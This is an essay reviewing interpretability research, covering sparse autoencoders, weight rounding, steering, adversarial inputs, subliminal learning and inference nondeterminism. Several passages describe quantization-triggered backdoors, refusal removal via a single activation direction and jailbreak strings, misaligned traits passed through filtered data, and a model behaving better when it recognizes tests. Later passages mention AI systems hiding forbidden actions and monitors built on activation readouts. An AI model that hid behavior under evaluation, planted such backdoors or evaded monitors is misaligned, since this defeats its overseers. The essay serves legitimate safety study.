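*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true, or canonical, features, as researchers had once hoped. A canonical set would be unique, complete and indivisible. The test used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

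The small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure." Adding such features to the smallest dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

The large dictionaries contained features that could be divided further, because training penalizes active features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, such as "blue square," with only one active at a time. The nine features add no information, but the penalty favors them. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It used about four of its 2,304 units to describe each feature and accounted for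 55% of the variance in those directions. A feature for Einstein, for instance, separated into units for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. They had to group related features by hand to get a description at the level they wanted.

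The dictionaries of Leask and colleagues also allow a rough check for a privileged level, which should appear as a sharp bend in the error as the dictionary grows. The table shows how much GPT-2's loss rises when it runs on the rebuilt activations, as a share of the rise when those activations are set to zero.

| Features in dictionary | Remaining damage | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
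| 768 | 8.5% | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 4.5% | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 2.9% | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 2.2% | 1.21 |

The damage falls by 4.0 points, then 1.6, then 0.7, without a sharp bend at any size. If the trend continued, the damage would level off at about 1.7%, so dictionaries of this kind may be unable to capture part of the activations, however large they get. The evidence comes from only one layer of a small model, and the largest dictionaries may have needed more training, since all the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text.

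Autoencoders miss structure in a model's activations, and this structure affects the model's predictions. Gurnee showed in 2024 that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes a model's predictions two to four times as much as a random error of the same size. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark predicted about half of the error with a linear formula applied to the original activations. They also found that large autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as small ones.

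A natural unit should at least reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About half of the repeated features were near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 published transcoders, such copies made up about half of all feature activity in late layers, but far less in early ones.

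This makes neurons a candidate for the natural unit. But a transcoder is trained to imitate a layer of neurons, so it would probably copy many of them even if they represented nothing meaningful. Neurons also miss some specific concepts. For common two-word phrases such as "social security," the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase was really about that phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Making sense to people is not a reliable test of a description either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders, and even tests based on interventions, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

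### Detail that a network can lose

Rounding the weights is the simplest way to discard detail. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of rounding the weights of OPT-175B, Meta's language model, from 16 bits to 4 or 3. At 3 bits, each weight in a group can take only eight values. The first method is simple rounding. The second adjusts the weights not yet rounded after each rounding, to cancel the effect of that rounding on the layer's output. The observable is the model's average loss on Wikipedia text.

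| Precision | Loss, simple rounding | Loss, compensated rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 4 bits | 2.36 | 2.12 |
| 3 bits | 8.9 | 2.16 |

Simply rounding the weights to 3 bits leaves the model not much better than random guessing, but rounding to the same precision hardly affects it when other weights are adjusted to compensate. The exact value of a weight therefore doesn't matter as long as the others make up for it, much as the lobster circuits kept their rhythm with very different conductances.

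A low average loss can also hide a large change in behavior. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models that behaved normally at full precision but, for example, wrote insecure code once a user rounded the weights. Rounding is normally harmless, but the researchers had put the difference between normal and harmful behavior in the digits that rounding removes.

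Networks can do without many of their activations too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a result from the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a mixture-of-experts model's loss by only 2.9%. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the smallest part of a model that approximates its output on a given input. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. Reproducing the rest of the distribution takes more of the network, so how much detail a modeler can drop depends on whether the observable is the most likely tokens or the full distribution.

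Other evidence comes from steering, which is adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One variable out of thousands therefore controls most of the observable, the refusal rate.

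In a more recent case, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Not every feature influences behavior this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering it will change the model's behavior.

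Steering shows that a direction can control an observable, but not that the direction is enough to predict the observable. A car's accelerator controls its speed, but the pedal's position alone doesn't predict the speed, which also depends on the gear and the slope of the road. The refusal direction is part of a closed description only if the model's other features determine how active it will be on the next prompt.

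### Detail that decides the output

Adversarial inputs show that small details can do a lot of harm when someone chooses them carefully. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see. An image classifier labeled the original a panda with 58% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

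They explained this with a linear score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are pixel values. Suppose all n weights have the same size m, but not the same sign, and each pixel value changes by ε, up or down. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects partly cancel, and the score typically moves by εm√n. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up, and the score moves by εmn. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so matching the signs moves the score nearly 390 times as far as random signs typically do. Testing a network with random noise can therefore make fine detail seem unimportant even when, in the worst case, it determines the answer. For this reason, any stated limit on the influence of discarded detail needs to specify whether it covers every change or only typical ones.

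The fine detail can even contain real clues to what a picture shows, which people can't see but networks use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made invisible changes to images so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, chosen at random, and then relabeled each image with that class. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. But a new network trained only on these images classified normal photographs correctly 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

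For language models, the counterpart is a prompt with odd spelling or a meaningless string of characters. Arditi and colleagues found that strings chosen to make a model comply with harmful requests suppress its refusal direction. A description that included this direction but summarized the prompt by its meaning would wrongly predict a refusal. Feature dictionaries can fail on the same kind of input. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognized the request.

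Detail can also matter in training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The team instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Misaligned behavior also passed through numbers, even after the team removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait when they examined the data.

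Their explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Let J describe how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly, and let Δ_T be the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

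Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the result no longer holds. In line with this, the traits generally didn't pass between unrelated models.

The observable is how the student behaves after training, and the coarse-graining is a summary of the data by its meaning. This summary is not closed, because two sets of numbers that look equally meaningless produce students that behave differently. A summary of the student by its features could still work, since a preference for owls might show up clearly in its activations even though nobody can find it in the data.

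### Rounding errors and diverging text

Sometimes a model does not reproduce its own output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. They set it to always choose the most likely token, which should have removed any randomness, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City."

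The cause was rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. When the team kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower.

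Small errors grow from the start in turbulence, but in a language model the choice of a token mostly removes them, much as a logic gate restores a voltage. A rounding error of one part in a thousand doesn't change the choice if one token has a probability of 90%. It changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, and the model then continues a different text.

The statistics should be much more stable than the text. Suppose the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and rounding shifts 0.1 percentage points of probability between tokens at each step. About 63% of 1,000-token texts would diverge somewhere even with the same random numbers, but each token choice would be almost exactly as likely as before. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model's accuracy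 varied by up to 9% between hardware setups. This may be chance rather than a change in the statistics, because one of their tests had only 30 problems. If a model has an even chance of solving each one, its score has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

Rounding differences can still matter if they are consistent and a later process uses the results. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates its weights, and the two round differently. In an experiment by He and colleagues, performance collapsed partway through training unless they corrected for the mismatch or removed it.

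Exact agreement over a long text is therefore too strict a standard for a replacement model. A fairer standard, as in tests of a brain emulation, allows as much variation as the original shows between runs. The 2025 replacement model fails this standard too, because it predicted a different next token from the original model on half of its test prompts, far more often than rounding could explain.

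### The change of priorities in 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain a model's mechanisms fully by splitting the model into understandable parts. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda and colleagues described as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by results.

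Lindsey argues that reading models' output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that fully explaining models' mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating their activations into text has gone better.

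*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Lindsey's team already bases some of its monitors on such methods but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

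These tools don't need closure. A monitor can show what a model is representing now without predicting what it will do next, just as a thermometer is useful even though today's temperature doesn't determine tomorrow's. But the monitor does have to be accurate about the present, and a description that allows a good reconstruction could still contain false statements if the second model doesn't use them.

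The best-known case for continuing with the original program is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay published by Goodfire that sets out a working hypothesis. It argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early and that superposition was the wrong explanation for why many seem to respond to unrelated patterns. An audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, found that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. Many of the neurons that seem confusing turn out to have started with one pattern and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself."

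Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly support the claim. They found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that the neurons looked more mixed when they included weaker activations.

Neither position follows from the presence or absence of scale separation. A complete account can be out of reach even when the scales separate perfectly. The bits in a processor form a closed level, but there are billions of them, and a list of what each one does would not be a short explanation of the software. The limited success of feature dictionaries also doesn't prove that no better level exists, because the dictionaries may be the wrong choice of variables. We would expect the steady decline of the error in GPT-2 if the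 network had no privileged level, but also if it had one and the tool were poor.

Cammarata's evidence doesn't establish scale separation either, because a description that includes every neuron is the network itself and is therefore automatically closed. If each neuron is also easy to understand, that is very good news for interpretability because people can read the detailed level, but it doesn't show that they can leave it out. Networks keep most of their performance after losing their weakest activations, which is better evidence that detail can be left out. So far, that evidence mostly concerns average loss and the next token on ordinary text, while the monitors Lindsey describes have to catch rare behavior that a model may conceal.
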